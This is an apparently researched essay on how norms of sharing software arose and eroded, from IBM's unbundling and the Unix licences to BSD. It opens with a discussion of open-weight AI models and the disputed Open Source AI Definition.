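# How norms of sharing software eroded or survived, and what that predicts for frontier AI

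## What does "open" mean for software, research and AI models?

Open source is the practice of publishing a computer program so that others may read, change and share it. When companies began to sell computers in the 1950s, users could read the programs that ran on them, and developers wrote many of those programs together, as Paris, Moon and Guo recount in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025). By the 1980s proprietary software was on the rise, and a "free software" movement formed to defend the older practice. In 1998 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) took up the cause under the name "open source", which had fewer political overtones. The OSI maintains a definition of open source and approves licences that meet it.

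Companies that build large AI models now face a similar choice. They can publish a model or sell access to it, and they can tell other researchers how they made it or keep that secret. "Open" has several meanings, and how much the history of software can teach about this choice depends partly on what the word means for software and for AI.

### Source code and the law around it

Source code is the human-readable form of a program, the form programmers read and edit. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine-readable form that runs. Anyone with the source can easily produce the binary, but turning a binary back into something a person can understand has traditionally been slow, expert work. A company that ships only binaries can therefore sell a program without giving buyers what they need to change it.

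Such a company can use three kinds of legal protection. Copyright gives the author of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, and it covers the text of a program but not the idea behind it. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited term, usually twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. A trade secret is information that the law protects only as long as its owner takes care to keep it secret, and a rival who works out the same thing independently is free to use it. A firm can combine these protections, for example by holding copyright in a binary that it sells to thousands of customers while treating the source as a trade secret.

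A licence is the owner's permission to do things that the law would otherwise forbid, usually with conditions. A permissive licence lets anyone reuse the code, including in closed products. A copyleft licence also allows reuse, but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source on the same terms. Both count as open source. Programmers call code that the public may read but not freely reuse "source available" rather than open source.

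Research is open when researchers publish enough detail for another group to repeat the work, which now often means data and code as well as a paper. Licences matter less than in software, because copyright in a paper protects its wording, and any reader may use the method it describes unless someone has patented it. Publication is hard to take back, because a published method can no longer be a trade secret.

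### What weights are

Developers create an AI model by writing code that defines its structure and a training procedure, then running that procedure on a very large body of data. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, the numbers that together determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions of weights, and a programmer who reads them as if they were source code will learn very little.

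An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The practical difference is large, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines for the cost of hardware and electricity, or pay a host they choose. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. But the weights contain no legible record of which texts the developer used, what it filtered out, or what it tried and dropped.

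Comparing a model's weights to a binary, and its data and training code to source code, is about half right. As with a binary, people can run the weights without seeing how they work. But weights are fairly easy to modify, unlike a binary, because fine-tuning works on them directly. A model also has no equivalent of the readable program text that would settle what it does. Even a person with every document and dataset would have to find out much of its behaviour by experiment.

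Those materials allow better experiments. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which published the full training dataset and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers added new information to the data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it.

### The Open Source AI Definition and the quarrel over data

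The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition takes over the four freedoms of free software: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. It also takes over an older principle, that these freedoms mean little unless people hold the "preferred form" for making changes. For a program, that form is the source code. For a machine-learning system, Open Source Initiative requires three things:

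- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

A model is open-source AI if it comes with all of this, on terms that allow the four freedoms. A model released with only its weights does not qualify, even if their licence is permissive.

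The third item, data information, caused the dispute because it requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it. The description must cover everything used in training, including material that nobody can legally share. Developers must also list the public datasets and those available from third parties, and state where to get them. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* goes somewhat further than the wording of the definition and adds that developers must share any data that is free to copy and redistribute.

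The OSI's reasons are mostly legal. Patients may agree to have their records used in training but not published. European copyright law allows developers to train on protected works but gives them no right to redistribute them, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). If the definition demanded every dataset, the OSI argues, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models trained on fully open data. The OSI also cites the judgment of volunteers who helped draft the definition that the training and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a system than the data did.

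Critics think this leaves out the most important part, the training data. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", because the data is how the model gets programmed. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor to the OSI's forum compared PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, with Llama, Meta's family of models. If every PostgreSQL binary disappeared, anyone with the source could recompile it at once, but if every copy of Llama's weights disappeared, nobody could rebuild them without the data and the code. Bradley Kühn (2024) complained in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public cannot reproduce a system that meets the definition. He attributed this to the OSI's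 unwillingness to publish a standard that no existing system could meet.

The thought experiment proves slightly less than it seems to, because the data and code would probably yield a similar model rather than the lost one. Training is hard to repeat reliably, even for the people who did it the first time. Rebuilding a model also takes resources that only a few organisations have, and Paris and colleagues emphasise this difference from ordinary software.

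A programmer uses the same source code to change a program and to rebuild it. People can change a model by fine-tuning its weights without the original training data, but they may badly need that data to rebuild the model or find out why it behaves as it does. The OSI centred its definition on modification, while its critics care more about reproduction. Current practice supports the OSI on modification, but the critics have the stronger case on the freedom to study a system. The Olmo experiment, which the OSI itself cites, is good evidence for them.

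Neither side has moved much. A year on, two early critics, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, and Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK, had not changed their minds (FOSS Force, 2025). *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement as unresolved. Kühn did not claim to know the right answer. He expected finding it to take at least a decade and wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations" in the meantime. Version 1.0 was still in place in October 2026, when the OSI held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

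Most prominent developers do not meet even the OSI's data requirement, which critics find too weak. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the OSI asks for. Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases and found that none of the 27 open-weight ones gave access to training code or enough information to replicate the data. The second result partly follows from the method, because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases by access to much the same materials.

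Some models are fully open. Islam and Zaman counted fourteen entries as open source or reproducible, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But downloads have shifted towards less open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

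A model's licence is a poor guide to how open the model is. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 650,000 of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models examined had any licence. Of those, 61.5% had a standard open-source licence, and 12.1% had one that forbids particular uses, such as spreading disinformation. An open-source licence on a model's weights gives wide permission to use them, but it does not supply the missing code and data.

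Some researchers would rather measure openness by degree than set a threshold. The European Open Source AI Index does this by separately assessing the components that a developer can open or close. The OSI insists on a threshold, as it does for software. Legislators need one if they want to exempt open-source AI from some duty, but a measure of degree is needed to see whether a developer is becoming more or less open.

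### Three things that "staying open" can mean

A developer's promise to stay open can mean any of three things. The first is *continued use*, which means that what the developer has already released will remain usable. The second is *stable terms*, which means that the developer will not tighten the conditions, for example by relicensing (putting later versions of the same work under a different licence). The third and most ambitious is *continued release*, which means that the developer will also release the next version openly.

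People can keep using open code after its owner stops releasing new code, as happened with the operating system Solaris. Its owner, Sun Microsystems, began to publish the source code in 2005 under an open-source licence, as OpenSolaris. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and stopped publishing new source code as it was written, and the next major version, Solaris 11, was a closed product. This broke no licence, because an open licence binds the people who receive the code and leaves the copyright owner free to close the next version. The code Sun had already released kept its open licence, so a group of developers used it to start a fork, a separate line of development, called illumos, which outlived OpenSolaris.

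A company that has released a model can delete its own download page, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's machines, and Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, is expressly irrevocable. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) therefore goes too far, taken literally, when it says that a corporation "can withdraw tomorrow" a model released without its data and training code. The essay bases this claim on there being "no GPL for weights", and credits the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, with making openness irreversible for software. But the GPL never obliged a sole copyright owner to release the next version.

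The essay is more convincing about what people can do after a withdrawal. The illumos developers had the source code, so they could continue the work themselves. People who have only the weights can keep running and fine-tuning the model, but they cannot remake it, and a successor has to come from somebody who can afford to train one.

A developer can keep a promise to release open weights while telling outsiders less about how it trained each new model. Islam and Zaman scored each release on 24 points of disclosure about its training and compared successive releases within ten model families. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from 6 points to 3 over six scored releases while it continued to publish weights. A lower score means that the later documents met fewer of the criteria, but it does not show that the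 company withdrew information or meant to conceal it.

### Norms, commitments and rules

Developers may share their work because their peers expect it, because they have promised to, or because somebody can make them. An openness norm is a shared expectation among practitioners that people will pass their work on. It rests on reputation rather than law, so scientists who hide their methods may lose standing with colleagues but are not legally liable. An openness commitment is an organisation's stated promise to release its current or future work. If a chief executive writes that the company will publish its next model, critics can quote the promise but usually cannot sue over it. An enforceable rule is an obligation that somebody can enforce through a court or regulator, such as a licence condition, a contract or a statute. In the Solaris case, the licence on the old code was an enforceable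 rule, but for future versions outsiders had only a norm and whatever Sun had promised before Oracle bought the company.

The use of the phrase "open source" is itself governed mainly by a norm. The OSI did not pursue a trademark on the phrase in the early days, as Kühn notes, so it can only object in public when Meta applies the phrase to Llama. The phrase can carry legal consequences once legislators write it into law. The European Union's AI Act has exemptions for open-source AI, and a company that relies on one may have to convince a regulator that its model qualifies as open source.

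Rules can also be weaker than they look. Most software licences depend on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. A ban that nobody can monitor also depends on the user's goodwill, much as a norm does. McDuff and colleagues, who favour licences that restrict harmful uses, concede that tools for checking whether users obey them are "severely lacking".

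## Why did computer makers stop giving software away?

In the mid-1950s programmers shared software without licences, and hardly anyone sold it. A company that leased a mainframe, a room-sized computer, got some programs from the manufacturer, had its own staff write others, and could ask other companies with the same machine for theirs. A mainframe typically cost $100,000 a year, according to Campbell-Kelly's *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (1995), so the salaries of a few programmers were a tolerable added expense.

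### Free programs for people with the right machine

Manufacturers "bundled" software, meaning they included it in the price of the hardware. IBM, the largest manufacturer, supplied operating systems (the programs that run the machine itself), compilers, and programs for common jobs such as payroll. It also ran a library of free programs. Hugh Williams and Burton Grad, who later helped IBM decide which software to charge for, described the library in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985). Its catalogue listed programs from IBM's own divisions, programs that branch staff had written for a single customer, and programs that customers had written themselves. Customers contributed gladly because programmers liked the recognition and nobody else was making money from their work, though some regretted it when strangers phoned them at home about bugs.

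Users also traded programs directly. Owners of IBM machines formed SHARE in 1955, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. IBM was replacing its 701 computer with the 704, and every customer faced the expense of rewriting much the same programs. *Intangible Machines* (Sherman, 2024) reports that SHARE's members exchanged more than 300 programs and that about 20 such groups existed by 1960. A badge from DECUS, the group for users of Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, reads "Steal from your friends".

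Giving software away suited IBM because it earned its money from hardware, which sold better when the software was free. Software was also cheap to make at first. No more than ten people wrote IBM's FORTRAN compiler, one of the largest such projects of the mid-1950s. Williams pointed out that customers were paying for the software anyway in the price of the machine. Grad remembered a joke at IBM that, for the smaller computers, a long catalogue of programs mattered more than whether any particular one worked.

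Software sharing was limited even in these years. Kelty (2008) points out in *Two Bits* that computers differed so much that a program for one make was useless on another, so programmers had little reason to share with users of other makes. Manufacturers developed each new model in secret and saw no benefit in standard source code that would run on any machine, because it could only help their competitors. Even within the user groups, Campbell-Kelly found no evidence that members exchanged major programs of competitive value, and Sherman mentions complaints at the time that members kept the costly ones to themselves.

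There was a norm of sharing software, but it mostly covered modest tools and held among customers of the same supplier. They gave up little by sharing these tools while there was no market for them.

### Selling against a free product

A market for software became possible in the 1960s. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so a single program could have thousands of buyers. According to Sherman, the number of computers in the United States rose from about 4,000 in 1960 to 48,500 in 1970. Campbell-Kelly estimates that computers became about a hundred times more powerful during the decade, while programmers became two or three times more productive at best. Most companies could no longer afford to write all the software their machines could run.

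Applied Data Research (ADR), a small firm in Princeton, New Jersey, entered this market almost by accident. It wrote programs under contract for manufacturers, who then gave them away. One was an early compiler for the business language COBOL, which RCA gave away in 1962, as ADR's co-founder Martin Goetz recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin A. Goetz* (1996). According to Goetz's account in the museum's *Applied Data Research Inc. (ADR)* (2010), RCA asked in 1964 for a program that would draw flowcharts, the diagrams that show a program's logic, and then lost interest. ADR spent $5,000 to $10,000 writing one anyway, called it Autoflow, and offered it for $2,400 to the hundred or so owners of one RCA model, two of whom took it.

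A version of Autoflow for IBM's computers attracted far more interest, but IBM already had a free program called Flowcharter. Flowcharter was worse because programmers had to describe each chart by hand, whereas Autoflow worked directly from the program's code. Many customers still preferred to ask IBM to improve Flowcharter, and waited.

ADR also had to stop people from copying Autoflow while the law on software was unsettled. Its lawyer suggested leasing the program for three years at a time and calling it "equipment", because contract law clearly limited what customers could do with leased equipment. In 1965 ADR applied for a patent on Autoflow and warned IBM that IBM's own automatic flowcharting program might infringe it. Goetz received the first American software patent in 1968, for a method of sorting data rather than for Autoflow. The patents were partly a matter of status. In the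 Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Martin Goetz* (2002), Goetz said that people who sold software felt like "second-class citizens" when others thought it should be free and unpatentable. IBM opposed software patents and proposed a separate registration system.

The other pioneer was Informatics, a California contractor that spent an estimated $500,000 developing Mark IV, a program for managing files of data. Venture capitalists were not yet interested in software, so five large companies, including the insurer Prudential, put up $100,000 each. Informatics launched Mark IV in 1967 at $30,000, which astonished customers who were used to paying nothing. The company had sold 44 copies by late 1968.

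### How much did antitrust law have to do with it?

In August 1967 ADR's patent lawyer sent IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, a letter that Sherman quotes. The lawyer complained that IBM was violating antitrust law by tying its own flowcharting programs to sales of the System/360 and so setting a market price of zero for such programs. ADR took the same complaint to the Justice Department, which was already looking into IBM's dominance in hardware. In 1956 IBM had signed a consent decree with the department over its leasing practices, and AT&T had accepted one that kept it out of the computer business.

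On 6 December 1968 IBM announced that it would "unbundle", or price software and services separately from hardware. The Justice Department still sued in January 1969, and ADR sued in April. In June IBM said that from January 1970 it would charge for a list of programs, including seventeen from the division that sold to customers, while operating systems would stay free. It also cut hardware prices by three percent, which many customers thought far too little.

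Historians disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit led IBM to charge separately for software. In 1995 Campbell-Kelly considered the question unsettled. IBM attributed the change to the cost of software, which had grown from about a twentieth of its research and development spending in 1960 to about a third in 1969. Every customer was paying for that software whether they used it or not. Three economists who had advised IBM's defence team found nothing in the trial record to connect unbundling with the government's case. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues more generally that computer companies have bundled and unbundled products throughout their history, so IBM would probably have unbundled its software anyway.

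People involved in IBM's decision to charge separately for software mostly attribute it to fear of an antitrust suit. Watts Humphrey, who ran programming development at IBM, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that a corporate committee studied how to price software while managers were very worried about a federal suit. The lawyers told them that if a court found IBM to be a monopoly, tying one product to another would be illegal in itself, without proof of further harm. According to *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), Marshall thought IBM would lose if it had to defend bundling, and its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to unbundle in the hope of a quick settlement. Williams told the Computer History Museum that IBM acted mainly to avoid a Justice Department suit and would have waited another five years if it could.

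These are memories, some recorded decades later, but they are more persuasive than the absence of such a motive from the trial record, since IBM's lawyers had no reason to mention it there. Kelty describes unbundling as partly a response to the government's suit. That cannot be quite right, because IBM announced unbundling a month before the suit, but IBM could see the suit coming, so the timing does not rule out the motive.

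The behaviour of IBM's rivals is better evidence than anyone's memory. Campbell-Kelly notes that several went on bundling for a few years to win customers from IBM, so giving software away was evidently still profitable for a manufacturer with no monopoly to defend. By the mid-1970s, though, charging separately for software was normal across the industry. Antitrust law probably determined when IBM stopped bundling, but even without it, rising costs would probably have ended most bundling some years later.

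IBM also gave up as little as it could, charging for programs but keeping its operating systems free. Grad and his colleagues knew of no principle behind this distinction, so they expected the first strong lawsuit to end it within about two years. It was a problem for ADR, whose new product for writing programs at a terminal had to compete with TSO, a free part of IBM's operating system. ADR settled its suit in August 1970 for $2 million, and TSO stayed free. No other software firm forced IBM to drop the distinction, and it lasted until the late 1970s. By then IBM had its own reasons to charge. Amdahl, a rival manufacturer, had begun in 1975 to sell computers that ran IBM's operating systems, so IBM's free software was helping to sell Amdahl's hardware.

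### From a free good to an industry

Unbundling affected ADR mainly by changing its customers' attitudes. It "created legitimacy" for the business, Goetz said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin A. Goetz* (1985), and people began to get used to paying. Mark IV had 170 installations by the spring of 1969, before IBM had charged anyone for a program, and 600 by 1973. Life insurers had largely relied on IBM's free software in the 1960s, but by 1972 they could choose among 275 packages from 81 vendors.

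The software industry was tiny in 1970 and large by 1985, though the figures are rough. Campbell-Kelly puts the revenue of all American software firms in 1970 at under $500 million, or 3.7 percent of the computer business. He also cites an estimate from the time of $70 million for packaged programs and $650 million for programs written under contract, which adds up to more than his total. He gives about $2 billion for 1979, $10 billion for 1982 and $25 billion for 1985. The fivefold rise from 1979 to 1982 is much faster than the growth of "20 percent a year or more" that he reports for the decade, probably in part because people changed what they counted.

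Williams said that IBM licensed only the software it charged for, and that its free operating systems had carried no licence or copyright. But IBM could charge for software without keeping the source code secret. Through the 1970s, many of its customers still received source code for the programs they paid for, and they used it to fix faults and adapt the software to their needs.

### Bill Gates and the hobbyists

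The argument about paying for software started again with the personal computer. In 1975 a small company called MITS began selling the Altair, which appealed to hobbyists who had almost no connection with mainframe software firms. Campbell-Kelly compares the hobbyists' culture to amateur radio. Bill Gates and Paul Allen, the founders of Microsoft, wrote a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair with Monte Davidoff. Members of the Homebrew Computer Club in California obtained a paper tape of the program, copied it and passed the copies around.

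In February 1976 Gates published *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*. He wrote that fewer than a tenth of Altair owners had bought BASIC, and that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour of work. He told readers that "most of you steal your software" and asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing. ADR had made the same case against IBM, but Gates was competing with free copies of his own program, made by his customers.

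Many hobbyists were furious, because they saw sharing useful programs as ordinary good manners. Some also objected to the price. MITS sold BASIC cheaply to people who also bought its unreliable memory boards, and charged everyone else several hundred dollars. Jim Warren, who edited the hobbyist magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, replied that nobody would bother to steal software that was free or cheap enough. Hobbyists were already writing a small free alternative, Tiny BASIC, and printing its code in magazines for others to type in and improve.

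Tiny BASIC showed that volunteers would write software for each other and give it away. But it was a very small program, so it did little to answer Gates's question about who would spend years writing, testing and documenting a large program for free.

### The law catches up

Gates called copying theft, but in 1976 it was unclear how far the law protected programs from being copied. The US Copyright Office had accepted programs for registration since 1964, though it doubted that copyright covered them. By the start of 1977 it had registered only about 1,200, most of them from IBM and another manufacturer, Burroughs. To register a program, its owner had to publish it and deposit a readable copy, so registration did not suit a firm that wanted to keep its source code as a trade secret. Some of the pressure for registration came from lenders. Sherman tells of a bank that wanted something to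 hold as security and would not lend to a software company until it had registered its main programs.

In 1974, Congress set up a commission, known as CONTU, to advise on copyright and new technology. Its final report, in 1978, recommended that copyright explicitly cover programs. One commissioner, the novelist John Hersey, dissented, arguing that a program in the form that runs on a computer is part of the machine and communicates nothing to a human reader. Congress sided with the majority. In December 1980, it added a definition of "computer program" to the Copyright Act, along with a right for the owner of a copy to make any copies needed to run the program or back it up.

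Hersey's objection soon came before the courts. Franklin Computer admitted that it had copied Apple's operating system so that its own machine could run programs written for the Apple II. It argued that copyright could not protect a binary stored in a chip, since nobody would read it, and that an operating system was a method of running a machine rather than a work of authorship. A district court was doubtful enough to refuse Apple a preliminary injunction. In August 1983 a federal appeals court reversed in *Apple v. Franklin*, holding that copyright protects binaries as well as source code, and operating systems as well as other programs.

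A company could now keep its source code secret and rely on copyright to protect the binary. Before that, ADR needed a lease that described its program as equipment.

In February 1983, before the ruling, IBM announced an "object code only" policy, under which it would supply new software as binaries without the source. Members of SHARE, who had been trading source code for almost thirty years, protested for years, but IBM kept the policy.

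## Why was Unix shared, then closed, then freed?

IBM gave software away to help sell its computers. An antitrust settlement kept AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, out of the computer business. So when two AT&T researchers wrote an unusually good operating system called Unix, the company let universities have it, including the source code, for a few hundred dollars.

### The 1956 consent decree

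In 1949 the US government sued AT&T to force it to give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both parties accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay in the regulated telephone business and license its patents to other companies. Some became royalty-free, as the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time, and AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty for others. The decree also kept AT&T out of the computer business. AT&T's managers did not consider this a very significant concession, according to an essay on the history site Bunk.

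Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which had just pulled out of a larger operating-system project at MIT. They had no budget and worked on discarded equipment. According to Kelty, they eventually got a better machine by pointing out that the labs needed to typeset patent applications. They presented Unix at a conference in November 1973. McKusick, one of the programmers who later ran the Unix project at the University of California, Berkeley, recounts in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999) that Bob Fabry, a Berkeley professor, was in the audience and wanted a copy, and that a tape arrived two months later.

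A university paid about $150 to $800 for Unix. A company paid around $20,000 for the source and about $8,000 for a binary licence for each additional machine. The tape usually held the binary, the documentation and the source. Researchers could change the program as they liked, but they had to keep it secret. They could not pass it on outside their university, publish any part of it or use it to make a commercial product.

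Unix was proprietary from the beginning. Campbell-Kelly once called it "non-proprietary", and Kelty thinks this slip is common because people confuse who owned Unix with how widely AT&T distributed it.

The decree's ban on other lines of business probably did more to get Unix shared than its patent clause did. AT&T could not market Unix as an ordinary product, so it lost hardly any sales by letting universities have it. Peter Salus, who wrote a history of Unix, traces the cheap licences to the patent clause, but the decree did not oblige AT&T to hand over Unix. AT&T protected Unix mainly as a trade secret, so a patent licence would not have given anyone the source code.

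Early Unix users remember the decree as the reason, though not in much detail. In a mailing-list exchange, Steinhart (2017, *V7 Addendem*) could only "seem to recall" that it was illegal for AT&T to sell software. Clem Cole, who had received Unix from AT&T, replied that the company's behaviour was all left over from 1956.

### Sharing beyond the licence

AT&T offered no official support, so users had to repair Unix themselves, with informal help from Bell Labs researchers. When Berkeley's first copy kept crashing, Thompson would telephone the machine room, and a graduate student would put the receiver into a modem so that Thompson could examine the computer from New Jersey. Users sent their own fixes back to Bell Labs and expected to receive other people's. By 1975 they had a users' group, which took the name USENIX after Bell Labs objected to "Unix" in the title of the group's newsletter.

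The fixes were a problem for AT&T's lawyers, who wanted one licence to cover one unchanging piece of software. Outsiders had written many of the fixes, so it was unclear whether AT&T owned them. Thompson thought of Unix as continuously changing. On his way to Berkeley to teach for a year, he stopped at the University of Illinois and left a tape of all the changes since the last release, telling a colleague there that he "wouldn't mind if it got around".

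Lou Katz, another early user, remembered a tape called "the 50 fixes", presumably the same one. The lawyers kept delaying its release until somebody "found a tape on Mountain Avenue", the street where Bell Labs stood. The lawyers then called every licensee, tried to trace the copies, and threatened anyone who did not destroy them. Katz did not tell them where he got his copy, and he doubted that anyone else did.

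Unix also spread as a text. John Lions, who taught at the University of New South Wales, produced a book for his students that contained the complete source code of the sixth version with a line-by-line explanation. Students then had almost no other way to read a working operating system. AT&T allowed Lions to supply single copies to existing licence holders, and Bell Labs later distributed the book on similar terms. Nearly everyone else read a photocopy. Peter Reintjes recalled that his group obtained what looked like a fifth-generation copy, and that one of them spent the night making a sixth, although a warning on the first page prohibited copying. He listed "we were breaking the law" among the remarkable things about the experience.

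Programmers at universities and Bell Labs thus had a strong norm of openness that went well beyond what AT&T had agreed to. By 1980, Kelty writes, Unix was "the most widely and deeply understood trade secret in computing history". AT&T's lawyers had reason to worry, because such wide circulation put Unix's legal protection as a trade secret at risk. But as long as AT&T could not sell Unix on the open market, a leaked copy cost it little money, and it mostly left the programmers alone.

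### AT&T closes Unix

AT&T began to tighten its terms while the 1956 decree was still in force. It released the seventh version of Unix in about 1979 under a licence that barred universities from studying the source in courses. Andrew Tanenbaum, who taught operating systems at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, wrote that AT&T had begun to see Unix as a valuable product and wanted to protect it as a trade secret. In response, many universities dropped Unix and taught only theory.

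Tanenbaum wrote a replacement called Minix, which worked like a small Unix but contained none of AT&T's code. His publisher sold it, including the source code, with his 1987 textbook. AT&T could keep its own code from students as a trade secret, but it could not stop Tanenbaum from writing a different program on the same principles. Minix was not free software, because the publisher held the copyright. Tanenbaum also turned down most of the improvements users suggested, to keep it simple enough for undergraduates. By the late 1980s Minix's online discussion group had 40,000 members, and in 1991 Linus Torvalds used Minix as a starting point for Linux.

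The Bancroft Library's *Berkeley Software Distribution Records* also dates AT&T's first commercial sales of Unix to 1979. Later releases came from a separate AT&T group that wanted stable commercial products, so Bell Labs researchers could no longer collect and redistribute everybody's changes. Berkeley took over that job.

The legal restraint was also loosening. In September 1981 a federal judge interpreted the 1956 decree as allowing AT&T to offer some unregulated equipment and services through a separate subsidiary, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph*. The government had already brought another antitrust suit, and on 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to a settlement that would break up its telephone system. The court approved a modified version that August (Congressional Research Service, 1984). The break-up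 took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T lost its local telephone companies and gained the right to sell computers and software.

AT&T soon tried to change Berkeley's terms. Under earlier licences it had claimed only software that contained its code. The 1984 licence for System V, its commercial version of Unix, also seemed to claim any program "based on" that code, which would have covered much of what Berkeley had written. The university asked for a meeting. AT&T said it had not meant to change anything, and in May 1985 it confirmed in a letter that it claimed no ownership of Berkeley's modifications. Otis Wilson, AT&T's director of licensing, later said the policy was that each side owned its own work.

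In a court brief of January 1993, the Regents of the University of California said the fee for Unix had risen from about $1,500 for a 1978 version to more than $200,000 for the current one, and attributed the increase to the deregulation of AT&T. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because companies were paying about $20,000 for the source code in the 1970s and the later system did far more. Even from $20,000, though, the price had risen tenfold.

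Meanwhile other companies were selling their own versions, including Microsoft's Xenix, Sun Microsystems' SunOS and Digital's Ultrix. Each vendor added features to attract customers, so a program written for one version might not run on another. AT&T and others published standards for how programs should interact with Unix, which helped with compatibility but did not require anyone to share source code.

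### Would the market have closed Unix anyway?

The simplest reading of these events is that the law kept AT&T from selling Unix, so AT&T shared it, then stopped soon after the law changed. The changes to the licence and the price fit this reading well. The university's brief cites Wilson's testimony that AT&T became more commercial after the break-up, and he had no obvious reason to help the university's case.

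The ban on teaching came about five years before the break-up and about two years before the 1981 ruling, so neither explains it. AT&T evidently started to protect Unix once it thought Unix was worth money, and may have expected to sell it freely one day.

The simple reading also has trouble explaining the behaviour of companies that were never under the decree. Kelty notes that source code began to circulate more slowly in the early 1980s, as firms competed by adding features and building computers specially for Unix. Sun is the clearest example. Bill Joy, who had put together Berkeley's first releases, left in 1982 to help found it, and Sun based its operating system on Berkeley's code. Berkeley later wanted to use the part of SunOS that managed memory, but talks about Sun contributing it came to nothing. IBM, which was free to sell software, stopped supplying source with new programs in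 1983. The growing software market was probably pushing all these companies to share less source code.

But Unix spread so cheaply at first because of the decree, not the market. An ordinary computer company would probably have sold a system this good in the 1970s or kept it for its own machines, but under the decree AT&T could do neither. Universities therefore had roughly a decade to learn Unix, improve it and come to depend on it, and much of its later commercial value came from that work.

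The rival view is therefore about half right. Workstation makers would very likely have closed their own versions whatever happened to AT&T. But it is much less likely that AT&T could have charged $200,000 for the original while it was still a regulated telephone company. AT&T had also never promised to keep sharing Unix, so users had nothing to hold it to when its interests changed.

### How Berkeley replaced AT&T's code

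Berkeley's version of Unix started in 1977, when Joy packaged some of the department's add-on programs as the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. Over the next year he sent out about thirty free copies. By the end of 1979 BSD had grown into a complete operating system, but it still contained a lot of AT&T's code, so anyone who wanted it first needed an AT&T source licence.

The money came mainly from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its contractors used many different computers, and rewriting their software whenever they replaced one was expensive, so DARPA chose to standardise on Unix, which ran on many kinds of machine. In April 1980 it gave Berkeley an eighteen-month contract, followed by a two-year one with almost five times the funding. The main result was the August 1983 release, which included the Internet's TCP/IP protocols. More than 1,000 institutions licensed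 it within eighteen months, and for a few years most companies that sold Unix shipped it rather than AT&T's version.

As AT&T's fees rose, firms that wanted to build networking products for personal computers asked Berkeley for the networking code on its own. Berkeley and its contributors had written all of that code, so it needed no AT&T licence. McKusick dates the release to June 1989, but the university told the court it was November 1988. The permissive licence required only that users keep the copyright notice and credit the university. Berkeley charged $1,000 for a tape, and several hundred organisations paid, even though anyone who had a tape could copy it for anybody. The companies that kept their own improvements closed welcomed free code to build on.

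Keith Bostic, a programmer in the Berkeley group, then suggested releasing much more of the system. McKusick and another colleague, Mike Karels, said they would deal with the kernel, the core of the operating system, if Bostic could get hundreds of utility programs and a huge library rewritten. They privately assumed the idea would go no further. Bostic asked for volunteers over the network and at conferences to write each program from its published description, without using AT&T's code. Their only reward would be to have their names listed next to the programs they wrote. Within eighteen months they had replaced nearly all the important programs.

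Bostic took the list to his colleagues and asked about their progress on the kernel. The three spent several months removing AT&T's code from the whole system, file by file. They could not easily rewrite six kernel files, so they released the system without them in June 1991 as Networking Release 2, or Net2. Bill Jolitz, a programmer outside the group, wrote replacements for the six files within six months and put a complete system for personal computers online for free. Users who wanted to maintain it formed two groups, NetBSD and FreeBSD.

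This partly answers Bill Gates's 1976 question about who would do professional work for free. Volunteers wrote a large part of a serious operating system, but they had a detailed model to follow, and staff paid mostly from government research contracts had spent a decade on the difficult parts.

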